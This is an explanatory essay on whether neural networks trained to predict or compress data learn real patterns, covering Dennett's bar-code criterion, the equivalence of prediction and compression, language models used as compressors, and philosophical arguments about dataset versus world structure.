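# Whether neural networks trained to compress data learn real patterns

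## What it means for a network to learn a real pattern

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on data and correcting its errors. Many networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn by prediction. Given part of a text, an image or a series of measurements, they assign probabilities to the rest. Information theory links prediction to data compression, since anyone who can predict a sequence well can store it in fewer bits. In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed compression as the test of whether a pattern is real.

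Together the two ideas suggest an argument that what a well-trained network has learned is real, because training a network to predict data is training it to compress them, and a regularity that compresses data is a real pattern. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result and causes little controversy, but the rest of the argument is open to dispute. Philosophers disagree over whether compressing data is enough to make a pattern real. A pattern in the data may be missing from the part of the world that researchers collected the data to study. A network can predict well without containing anything that corresponds to the pattern in its predictions. Describing the network also takes bits, often a great many, so it is not obvious that training yields a short description.

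### Dennett's bar code

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, wanted to defend the reality of beliefs and desires, and he tried out his criterion on something simpler. He printed six small pictures, labelled frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five evenly spaced black squares, a pattern he called "bar code". He added random noise during printing. The squares are almost perfect in frame D but impossible to see in frame F, although the same program produced both.

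To decide when the bars are really there, Dennett asks how many bits it takes to send a frame. The crudest method is the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any picture. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. If such a message is shorter than the bit map, the frame contains a real pattern. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

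The size of the saving is easy to work out. Suppose that each dot flips to the wrong colour independently with probability *p*. An efficient code for the exceptions then needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the average number of bits it takes to say whether a given dot is an exception. A more naive code lists the position of each exception, at ten bits apiece. Dennett describes frames A and C as bar code with 25% noise; the table works the sum at that rate and, for comparison, at three others.

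| Noise rate | Expected exceptions | Bits, listing positions | Bits, efficient code | Saving of the efficient code over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

The rule for the bars adds a small, fixed number of bits to every row. At 25% noise, the message is still somewhat shorter than the bit map, so the bars are real by this test. At 50%, it is slightly longer, because the sender still has to state the rule even though the exceptions erase the bars. Dennett accepts that frame F therefore contains no real pattern. Although he knows that his program drew the bars, he finds the phrase "indiscernible pattern" self-contradictory.

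For Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so patterns do not depend on who is looking. If frame B were rewritten in hexadecimal digits, a reader could hardly tell it from a random series, but the regularity would still be there. The "random" numbers that computers generate are a more extreme case. They look patternless, but the short program that generates them completely describes as many digits as one likes. So a network might learn real patterns that no person has noticed, and it might also miss real patterns.

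The criterion also doesn't pick out a single pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and accepts the noise. Brown has found a further regularity inside the noise and errs only 5% of the time, but his rule is much more complicated. Both get rich, so both patterns are real. If Jones's noise rate is 25%, his exceptions take 730 bits to encode and Brown's take about 258, so Brown has the shorter description as long as his extra rule takes fewer than about 470 bits to state. Dennett says the choice between them depends on practical matters such as how serious an error would be and how much calculation each rule requires. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, holds that a pattern's reality depends on its usefulness in explanation and prediction.

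### What compressibility leaves open

Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science at the University of Arizona, points out that any claim that data are compressible depends on which data are described and in what language. In Dennett's example, if only the first ten columns of the frame are described, the shortest rule is "all black" and the bar pattern is lost. The language matters too. At 10% noise, describing the frame as bars plus exceptions saves more than half the bits if the exceptions are encoded efficiently, but none if their positions are listed. One could even invent a language in which the single letter F stands for frame F. Dennett replies that a description must belong to a general system, and that a system with a name for every possible frame needs names 900 bits long. This answers the single-letter trick well, but leaves many general systems to choose from. The choice matters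 less for long data, because switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits.

Millhouse makes a more basic objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett treats a simple, high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. Millhouse argues that what data scientists do in practice complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. A model need not be a compressed copy of the data it describes. For example, a program that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats may greatly shorten the list of labels for someone who already has the photographs, without shortening the photographs themselves. As the Santa Fe Institute reports, Millhouse holds that compressibility alone is not sufficient. He would also count the work of interpretation. According to a summary by the website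 Geometry Matters, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be.

### Networks, training and features

The cat program is also the standard example of a neural network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes one that takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of parameters (the weights), adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The final layer gives a probability for "cat" and one for "not a cat".

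Before training, a network's parameters and outputs are arbitrary. Training repeatedly compares the output for each example with the correct answer and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. For networks that predict, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits needed to encode the next item using the network's predictions. Engineers then test the network on data not used in training, because a network can also memorize its training data. Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which networks perfectly fitted random labels, which followed no rule, while the same kind of network generalized well from real labels. A low error on the training data is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a pattern.

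In one demonstration, Freeborn trained a network with about 700 parameters on 262,144 sample points around a smooth mathematical landscape with a central peak and a crater. The network reproduced the landscape approximately, as a patchwork of flat facets, because a ReLU network can only join flat pieces together. If the corrections needed to recover the exact data are small, using about 700 numbers in place of 262,144 gives a much shorter description, and by Dennett's test the network has captured something real. But the network's description is far from the shortest, since the formula that generated the landscape fits on one line. It also contains creases between the facets, which come from the network's design and don't exist in the landscape.

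As a network processes an example, it produces many intermediate values, which make up its internal activity. A feature is a direction (a particular weighted mixture of these values) or other component of that activity that corresponds to some property of the input and affects the output. Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book, explains how features build up in an image network that detects bananas. Later layers combine the features of earlier ones, and the resulting features are steadily less sensitive to incidental detail. For example, an early feature might respond to an edge at one spot in the picture, while a late one might respond to a banana anywhere in it.

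### Patterns of the dataset and patterns of the target

In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, Millhouse says that information theory supplies criteria for patterns in data, and that Dennett adapts them to patterns in the world. This step from data to the world matters little for the printed frames, because the frames are the whole subject, but it matters a good deal for networks. People collect photographs, texts and measurements to learn about something else, the target, and the collecting adds its own regularities to the data.

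*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from astronomy. Astronomers on the ground record starlight through the Earth's atmosphere, where ozone absorbs some of it and leaves dark lines in the spectra. The lines recur, so they help to compress the spectra and to predict new ones from the same observatory. For a network meant to learn about stars, they are a dataset pattern, which is a regularity that compresses the collected data but comes from how people gathered, labelled or processed them, and is absent from the target, in this case the stars. Learning the lines would not help the network with spectra from a telescope in space.

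McAllister doubts that compression could ever sort such cases. Any dataset can be split into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways. Suppose that a structure in the world causes one pattern in a dataset, while nothing causes a second. By keeping the structure and rearranging everything else that affects the measurements, one can change the noise until the second pattern compresses the data better than the first. Compression would then favour the bogus pattern. This is less of a problem for Dennett than it may seem, since he never required the best compression and could count both patterns as real patterns in the data. But on that reply, one can no longer infer a particular cause from the fact that a pattern compresses the data. McAllister himself concludes that all patterns in data have an equal claim to be real, because something in the world must produce every component of a measurement.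 Even if he is right, we still can't learn about the stars from the ozone lines, so for a network it is more useful to ask what in the world a pattern comes from.

The same gap appears in an account that is much more favorable to compression. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that a brain extracts real patterns from its senses by reducing its prediction errors, and he describes a large language model as a heavily compressed version of its training text. He then considers a brain in a vat that receives from a computer exactly the same signals as a normal brain. It would find exactly the same patterns, and Gładziejewski calls them real in both cases, as descriptions of the structure in the signals. By the same reasoning, a network with access only to its data cannot distinguish between two sources that would have produced identical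 data. Freeborn, who applies Dennett's criterion to targets as well as data, accordingly holds that compression and prediction are not enough for a network to understand a target, and that stable principles must also connect its internal model to that target.

### Following a pattern and having a feature for it

A further distinction is between a pattern in a network's behaviour and a corresponding structure inside the network. Dennett and the philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed about a version of this distinction. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought that behaviour could follow a rule without any such structure, much as the design of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

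A network could predict each dot in the bar code by copying the dot directly above it. On a clean frame it would make no mistakes after the first row, yet nothing inside it would represent a bar. A second network might have a feature that is active wherever the rule calls for black, and use that feature to predict. The two are hard to tell apart from their outputs on a clean frame, but at 25% noise their error rates differ. The copier errs whenever noise has flipped either the dot or the one above it but not both, which happens 37.5% of the time, while the network with the feature errs 25% of the time. Better prediction can therefore be evidence that a network has a feature for the pattern, but it isn't proof, because a copier that took a majority vote over several rows above would close most of the gap.

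Researchers therefore have to look directly at a network's internal activity. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) report evidence from small recurrent networks and large language models that patterns in this activity mirror regularities in the training data. They call this the Reflection Hypothesis. Because the hypothesis is about the training data, a network could fully satisfy it by having features for patterns in the dataset.

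Some researchers hold that a network can predict well across enough varied data only by learning structure that exists in the world. Others think that networks learn whatever regularities the dataset contains, including those introduced by how the data was collected. A third view is that the design of a network and its training largely determine which regularities it can easily compress, and that its features reflect this design at least as much as the data or the world.

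## How predicting data and compressing data are the same task

Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good code stores an item in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability a model gives that item. An item with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. A model that predicts well gives high probabilities to the items that occur, so the code stores them in few bits.

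### Why a probability has a price in bits

The best codeword length for an item depends on its probability because short codewords are limited in supply. Suppose that each item has its own string of binary digits, called a codeword, and that a message consists of codewords run together. The receiver can split the message correctly as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. Using the codeword 0 therefore rules out every other string that begins with 0, which is half of all strings. A codeword of *L* digits uses up a fraction 1/2ᴸ of all strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no such code can have a shorter average length than one in which each item's fraction equals its probability *p*, which makes *L* = log₂(1/*p*).

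This formula rarely gives a whole number of digits. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the message as a whole. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, and each symbol shrinks the interval to a fraction equal to that symbol's probability. For example, if A has probability 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, A gets the first half of any interval, B the next quarter and C the last quarter. The encoder then processes the message BAC as follows.

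| Symbol | Part of the current interval | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | third quarter | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/4 |
| A | first half | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1/8 |
| C | last quarter | 0.59375 to 0.625 | 1/32 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities, which is 1/32. The numbers in this interval are those whose binary expansion begins 0.10011, so the encoder sends 10011. This message takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, while a code that used two bits for every letter would take six. A receiver who knows the probabilities and the length of the message can reverse the steps. Binary 0.10011 is 0.59375 in decimal, which lies in B's part of the first interval, then in A's part of the next, and so on.

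The encoder divides each interval according to the probabilities that the neural network gives after reading the message so far. The widths are seldom exact powers of two, so rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message, which is negligible for a long text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling is Compression*, work through the string "AIXI" with made-up probabilities. The last interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341, so the ideal length is about 5.7 bits, and the actual code, 0101010, has seven.

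The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the length of the whole code is the sum of log₂(1/*p*) over the items. This is the cross-entropy loss added up over the message. A network's loss on a text is thus the size of the compressed file, except for the rounding, and a training step that lowers the loss also shrinks the file. (Many programs report the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

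### The part of the cost that training can remove

Even a perfect model can't bring the cost down to zero if the source of the data is partly random. Let *P*(*x*) be the true probability of symbol *x* and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives it. The average cost per symbol is

Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(1/*Q*(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(1/*P*(*x*)) + Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which depends only on *P*. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra code length from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

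For the three-letter source above, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per symbol. A model that starts by giving each letter probability 1/3 uses log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits per symbol. Training can save at most the difference of 0.085 bits per symbol, or about 85,000 bits over a million symbols. Training can also make compression worse. If it raises the probability of A too far, to 0.98, and leaves 0.01 for each of the other letters, the model uses about 3.34 bits per symbol, more than twice the entropy.

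Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so a loss figure doesn't show how much further the loss could fall. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite results for Wikipedia in which the general-purpose compressor gzip uses 2.58 bits per byte of text and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use 0.85. On a different and harder collection, the much larger language models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B use 0.55 and 0.54. Some of that remaining half a bit is real unpredictability in what people write. Badger and Neligeorge also argue that a network whose training loss falls below the entropy of its data will generalize worse than one whose loss stops at the entropy, because the loss can only fall below it through memorization.

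The gap also depends on which source the data come from. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared how well two generations of Meta's Llama models compressed text from 83 successive months. Both compressed Wikipedia and BBC news about equally well up to 2020, when most of the first model's training data end. After that, the first model's compression worsened quickly, while the second model's held up better on both sources. On the news articles, the second model's compression stayed level until its own training data ended in September 2022, then declined sharply. The networks stayed the same throughout, and the divergence grew as the text changed.

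### From a compressor back to a predictor

A compressor is also supposed to work as a predictor. If it stores a message in *L* bits, one can treat the message's probability as 1/2ᴸ. To predict the next symbol, one compresses the text so far with each candidate added and measures how much longer the file gets. If adding "u" after "q" lengthens the file by one bit and adding "z" lengthens it by six, "u" is 32 times as likely. Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn gzip into a text generator. Given a passage about the House of Lords, it produced strings of near-random characters, whereas language models continued the passage in grammatical English.

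Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain part of this difference. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so measuring the file after every symbol introduces an error each time. Suppose a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which are odds of 3 to 2. Whole-bit lengths can only represent odds that are powers of two, and the closest is 2 to 1. Using those odds adds 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

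Their own construction works with complete messages. If one feeds random bits to a decompressor, they begin with a given *L*-bit codeword with probability 1/2ᴸ, so each message comes out at least as often as its code length implies. Prediction also requires the probability of each next symbol, which means adding up the probabilities of all the messages with a given beginning. There are far too many to list, but the sum is easy to compute if the compressor is monotone, meaning that it keeps messages in alphabetical order. The random strings that decode to messages with that beginning then form one unbroken run, and a quick search finds its two ends.

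The resulting theorem holds in both directions for programs that run in a reasonable time. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor whose average loss is within δ bits of the entropy into a compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of it. This compressor is monotone because arithmetic coding preserves order. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy yields a predictor that is also within δ bits.

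Without monotonicity, the second half can fail badly. Mazor and colleagues consider data made from a random string of *n* bits, the seed, and a function that stretches the seed into 2*n* bits that no practical test can distinguish from random ones. Each message consists of the 2*n* stretched bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can regenerate the rest. This takes *n* bits, exactly the entropy. A predictor must predict the stretched bits before it sees the seed, and no predictor that runs in a reasonable time can tell them from coin flips. Encoding the message with its predictions therefore takes at least nearly *n* bits more than the compressor needs. If the seed came first, the same data would be easy to predict, since a predictor could read the seed and compute everything after it.

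The example relies on one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Mazor and colleagues show that monotonicity is necessary if and only if a slightly weaker version of one-way functions exists. If none exist, any efficient compressor gives an approximately equivalent predictor. The step from compressor to predictor matters less for trained networks, because they start out as predictors, and a predictor can be turned into a compressor whether or not one-way functions exist. But if the example holds, a program can find a short description of some data even though no feasible next-item predictor can benefit from it.

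### Text models on images and sound

Delétang and colleagues made the equivalence widely known among AI researchers by using language models as compressors. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They compared it with gzip, with PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for images and audio, and with small transformers they trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

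| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, though it had almost certainly seen little of either in training. (The paper's abstract gives still lower compressed sizes, 43.4% of the original for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of both the images and the speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to in-context learning, a large network's ability to pick up regularities in its input without changing its parameters.

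Later work makes the result on sound and images look less general. Li and colleagues found that none of the models they tested could compress image and audio data well. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that earlier studies had used audio with only eight bits per sample, well below CD quality. Delétang and colleagues had used the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 to shrink eight-bit speech to 23.1% of its original size. Long and colleagues tried the same model on the same collection of speech at 16 bits and got 61%, slightly worse than FLAC's 57%. Across their twelve test sets, Llama 2 beat FLAC only once, on eight-bit recordings of spoken digits.

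Networks that Long and colleagues trained on audio did better, reducing the 16-bit speech to 47% of its original size and one set of eight-bit piano recordings to 13%, compared with 59% for FLAC. But FLAC compressed 24-bit audio better, reducing commercial music to 61%, compared with 68% for the networks. Long and colleagues suggest that many of the lowest bits at this depth are inaudible noise, which FLAC's simple method already stores in about as little space as possible. If so, those bits are part of the data's entropy, and a better model of music would not reduce the space they need.

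Chinchilla's figures also leave out the size of the network, which the receiver needs to reverse the encoding. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending one gigabyte of Wikipedia to someone who doesn't have the network would mean sending about 140 times the original. Counting parameters raises the rates to 14,048% for images and 14,021% for speech. The small transformer takes up only 6.4 megabytes, so it still compresses Wikipedia to 17.7% of its original size with its parameters included, well ahead of gzip. Chinchilla saves 24 percentage points over gzip on text, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar material to make up for its own size.

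### Two ways to pay for the model

In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the model, then the data compressed with it. The description length is the total size of both parts. Dennett's test with the bar code had the same form, a rule followed by its exceptions.

A prequential code avoids sending the model's parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model and the same training program. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained model. The receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies still match when the second item is sent. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each item as it is encoded, plus the length of the training program, which is usually short.

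The eight-symbol message AAABAAAA is enough to compare the two methods, using a model whose only parameter is the probability of A. For the two-part code, suppose the sender states how many of the eight symbols are A. This number has nine possible values, so encoding it takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. With the probability of A set at 7/8, each of the seven As takes 0.19 bits and the B takes 3. The data therefore take 4.35 bits, and the total is 7.52 bits.

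In the prequential code, the encoder and decoder both estimate the probability that the next symbol is A as (number of As so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2).

| Next symbol | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to it | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| Cost in bits | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

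The product of the probabilities is 1/72, so the total is log₂ 72, or 6.17 bits. Both codes are shorter than the eight-bit plain message, and the prequential code is the shorter of the two. It also needs extra bits because the parameter is unknown, which makes its early predictions poor, but it never uses bits on more precision than the data so far have supported.

When engineers train a network in a single pass over its data, the losses they record before each update add up to a prequential code length. Delétang and colleagues note that prequential codes give better compression for networks with very many parameters. They used two-part codes because the prequential method requires training the network during both encoding and decoding, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

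The two-part cost also looks different when one counts the data that a network trained on instead of a one-gigabyte test. If a network has *N* parameters of *b* bits each and trained on *T* tokens (the words and word fragments into which language models divide text), its parameters cost *Nb*/*T* bits per token. Badger and Neligeorge give 671 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek V3, whose parameters are public. At 16 bits per parameter this comes to

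671 × 10⁹ × 16 / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.72 bits per token,

or 0.36 at eight bits per parameter. In the tokenizer that Badger and Neligeorge use, a token of web text covers about four bytes. At that rate DeepSeek V3's 0.55 bits per byte is about 2.2 bits per token, and the parameters bring the total to about 2.9, compared with 32 for the raw text. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.55 comes from a test collection and not from the training data. But it shows that a network can be an absurdly long description of a gigabyte and a fairly compact one of everything it trained on. Whether trained networks come close to the shortest description is a separate question.

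The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of its shortest possible description, meaning the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). The computer-generated "random" numbers in Dennett's example have low Kolmogorov complexity. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so it is an ideal rather than a practical measure.

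Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s turns the same ideal into a predictor. It averages the forecasts of every possible prediction program, giving a program of *L* bits the weight 1/2ᴸ. As Delétang and colleagues show, its total loss on any data exceeds that of any *L*-bit program by at most *L* bits. Since *L* is fixed for a given program, the excess per item shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The bound equals the length of a two-part code that uses *L* bits to describe the program and the program's loss, in bits, to encode the data. But the theory assumes unlimited computing time, which no network has.

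### What code lengths leave open

These results all concern the probabilities a network outputs. Two networks that always give the same probabilities produce identical compressed files, whatever happens inside them. Such pairs are easy to make. For example, adding an exact copy of any unit in a ReLU network and halving the weights that lead out of both units adds a component to the internal activity without changing the output. In principle, a table that listed the probabilities for every possible context would also produce the same files, without computing anything that resembles a feature.

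In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 public language models compress recent web text, computer code and mathematics papers. The fewer bits a model needed per character, the higher its average score on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning, with a correlation of about −0.95. Compression and test scores both measure a model's outputs, so the correlation doesn't show how the better models arrive at their predictions.

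A network can make the same prediction using information in its parameters or in the text it is reading. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, prove that giving a network a longer context never increases the amount of information about its task that its parameters must hold to reach a given level of error, and may reduce it. They also fine-tuned language models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject later did better when given helpful documents and worse when given none. All the models were trained to predict well, but they differed in how much they stored in their parameters and how much they drew from the documents.

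## The case that good prediction requires structure found in the world

Two networks can make identical predictions by different methods, but some methods take far fewer bits to describe than others. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, are well-known defenders of the argument that the method with the shortest description for predicting text very well is to model the things people write about, because what they write depends on those things. Since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, because he regards good compression as closely related to intelligence. Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality that led someone to write it. He gave the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. To predict the name, a network would have to follow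 the plot and weigh the clues.

### Why a map costs less than a list

Suppose a collection of text gives the straight-line distances between 100 towns on a plain. A predictor that stores the distance for each of the 4,950 pairs in ten bits needs 49,500 bits. If it instead stores two twelve-bit coordinates for each town and calculates the distances from them, it needs 2,400 bits plus a short formula. The coordinates amount to a map, although no sentence in the text contains one. They also give the right distance for two towns that the text never mentions together, which the list of distances can't do.

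The text doesn't determine everything about the map. Turning the map upside down or reflecting it leaves every distance the same, so putting north at the top doesn't improve prediction. The argument therefore supports a claim about structure, meaning the relations the data depend on, not about every fact behind the data.

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue that grammatical structure, if it is real, is part of what lets a language model compress text. They borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, and because the block 144 repeats forever, anyone can work out that the millionth decimal digit is a 4 without finding the digits before it. Wolfram holds that there is no such shortcut for the digits of π, and that the success of language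 models shows language to be more like the fraction. That success is good evidence that text has structure a network can use, but it leaves open whether that structure belongs to the things people write about.

### Success that would otherwise be a miracle

A second argument starts from the success of networks rather than the cost of describing them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism in 1975 by arguing that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted this no-miracles argument to AI models in 2024, and Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel took it further in 2026. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, set out the argument in three steps, each of which takes as given how often models in the field succeed:

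1. If a model quasi-represents its target, it is likely to succeed.
2. If a model does not quasi-represent its target, it is unlikely to succeed.
3. Therefore, a model that succeeds probably quasi-represents its target.

A model that quasi-represents something can lead its users to conclusions about that thing, even if it isn't "about" it in the way a sentence or a thought is. Pizzochero and Ratti think quasi-representing a thing is close to capturing a real pattern in it.

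The frequency of success matters because the first two steps don't establish the third by themselves. Suppose that 90% of the models that quasi-represent their targets succeed, compared with 10% of the others. If half of all models in a field succeed, half of all models quasi-represent their targets, as do 90% of the successful ones. But if only 11% succeed, just over 1% of all models quasi-represent their targets, as do only about 10% of the successful ones. The argument is therefore strongest in fields where success is common. Those fields are hard to identify because researchers often discard failed networks without reporting them.

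Pizzochero and Ratti object to the argument's standard of success, which is making novel predictions. Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit that fact, and predicts it otherwise. Training builds a network, and Pizzochero and Ratti say that the real patterns in the training data guide this process, not the individual examples. So if a new example contains only those patterns, a correct answer is still an accommodation. If it contains none of them, the network can get it right only by luck.

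On a strict reading, "novel prediction" excludes nearly everything that networks get right. Even a network that captured its target perfectly would then almost never count as successful, so the first premise is false. On a looser reading, any correct answer on unseen data counts. But unseen data can share the quirks of the training data, including quirks of the measuring equipment, so success no longer shows that the network has captured the target. Testing under a distribution shift helps because some of the quirks change, but Pizzochero and Ratti think that these successes, too, are mostly accommodations. Training already explains an accommodated success, so it would not be a miracle even if the network had failed to capture the target.

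They support this with a test of ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters, trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill the gaps. For each correct answer, they measured how far the protein lay from its ten nearest neighbours in a sample of the training data, on a scale from 0 (it coincides with its neighbours) to 1 (it has nothing in common with them). The median over 5,583 correct answers was 0.17. However, they measured these distances between patterns of the network's own internal activity. A network that had learned what related proteins have in common would place a new protein close to its relatives, so a realist would also expect low scores.

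A realist can also deny that training fully explains success under a distribution shift. If a locksmith cuts a key to fit one lock, the cutting explains why it opens that lock, but if the key also opens the lock next door, the explanation has to include something the two locks share. Pizzochero and Ratti largely accept this point. When their tumour detector, trained on slides from one hospital, did almost as well on slides from another, they took it as evidence that the network had found features common to both. They reject the further step of treating such a success as a miracle.

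The strict reading is also hard to limit to networks. Kepler fitted an ellipse to observations of Mars, and it surely supports his idea that ellipses also fit the orbits of the other planets, even though those orbits share the pattern he had selected for. In response to a similar worry about general relativity, Pizzochero and Ratti say that Einstein chose his theory partly on principles that did not come from the data, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. This difference is real but seems to be a matter of degree, since engineers can build known symmetries of a problem into a network's design.

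I think the realist is left with a weaker argument than Putnam's, but a usable one.

If a network still predicts well in a new setting, dataset patterns that changed between the two settings can't explain its success. Patterns that stayed the same could still explain it, so more varied tests give stronger evidence that the network has learned structure found in the world.

### From Ptolemy to Newton

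A network can capture its target partially. The philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, hold that models capture more or less of a target's modal structure, meaning what could or must happen as opposed to what did happen. The term covers causes, laws, mechanisms and probabilities. A model captures modal structure to the extent that its regularities are projectible, meaning they continue to hold in new cases.

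Ladyman and Nefdt take their main illustration from astronomy. Geocentric models put the Earth at the centre and built each planet's path out of circles moving on circles. The best of them predicted positions in the sky to several significant figures. Because the predictions held for future dates, Ladyman and Nefdt credit these models with some modal structure, although the circles correspond to no real motions.

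Kepler's model puts the Sun at the centre, with Venus and Mercury inside the Earth's orbit, which explains why both planets must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. But the model describes only motions. Newton added the force that produces them, which also explains small departures of Mercury's orbit from an exact ellipse. Ladyman and Nefdt call Kepler's laws a lossy compression of the Newtonian orbits. General relativity later explained how gravity travels through space, which Newton had not.

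In Tycho Brahe's system, which falls between the first two models, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Ladyman and Nefdt note that it was as accurate as Copernicus's Sun-centred system. It also implies the same phases of Venus, because the Sun, Venus and the Earth have the same relative positions in both. Observing the phases therefore supported the arrangement that the two systems share, but did not show whether the Sun or the Earth is at rest.

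Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's astronomy and Kepler's. They accept that a model can predict successfully without accurately representing modal structure, though realists treat persistent success as a sign that it does represent it accurately. Their standard, at its lowest degree, is so easy to meet that even the lines ozone adds to starlight seen by ground telescopes meet it. To separate the target from the dataset, one has to say which new cases the regularity should cover.

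### Language and the things people write about

A language model could be a model of at least two things, language itself and the world that people use language to describe. The case for the first is much stronger, but some critics doubt even this and say that language models model only their training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that this confuses a network with a compressed image file. A JPEG file is meant to reproduce one picture, while a language model generalizes from the patterns in its data. Ladyman and Nefdt add that a body of text would not be predictable unless it had modal structure, and that this structure can't be wholly independent of the language the text is written in.

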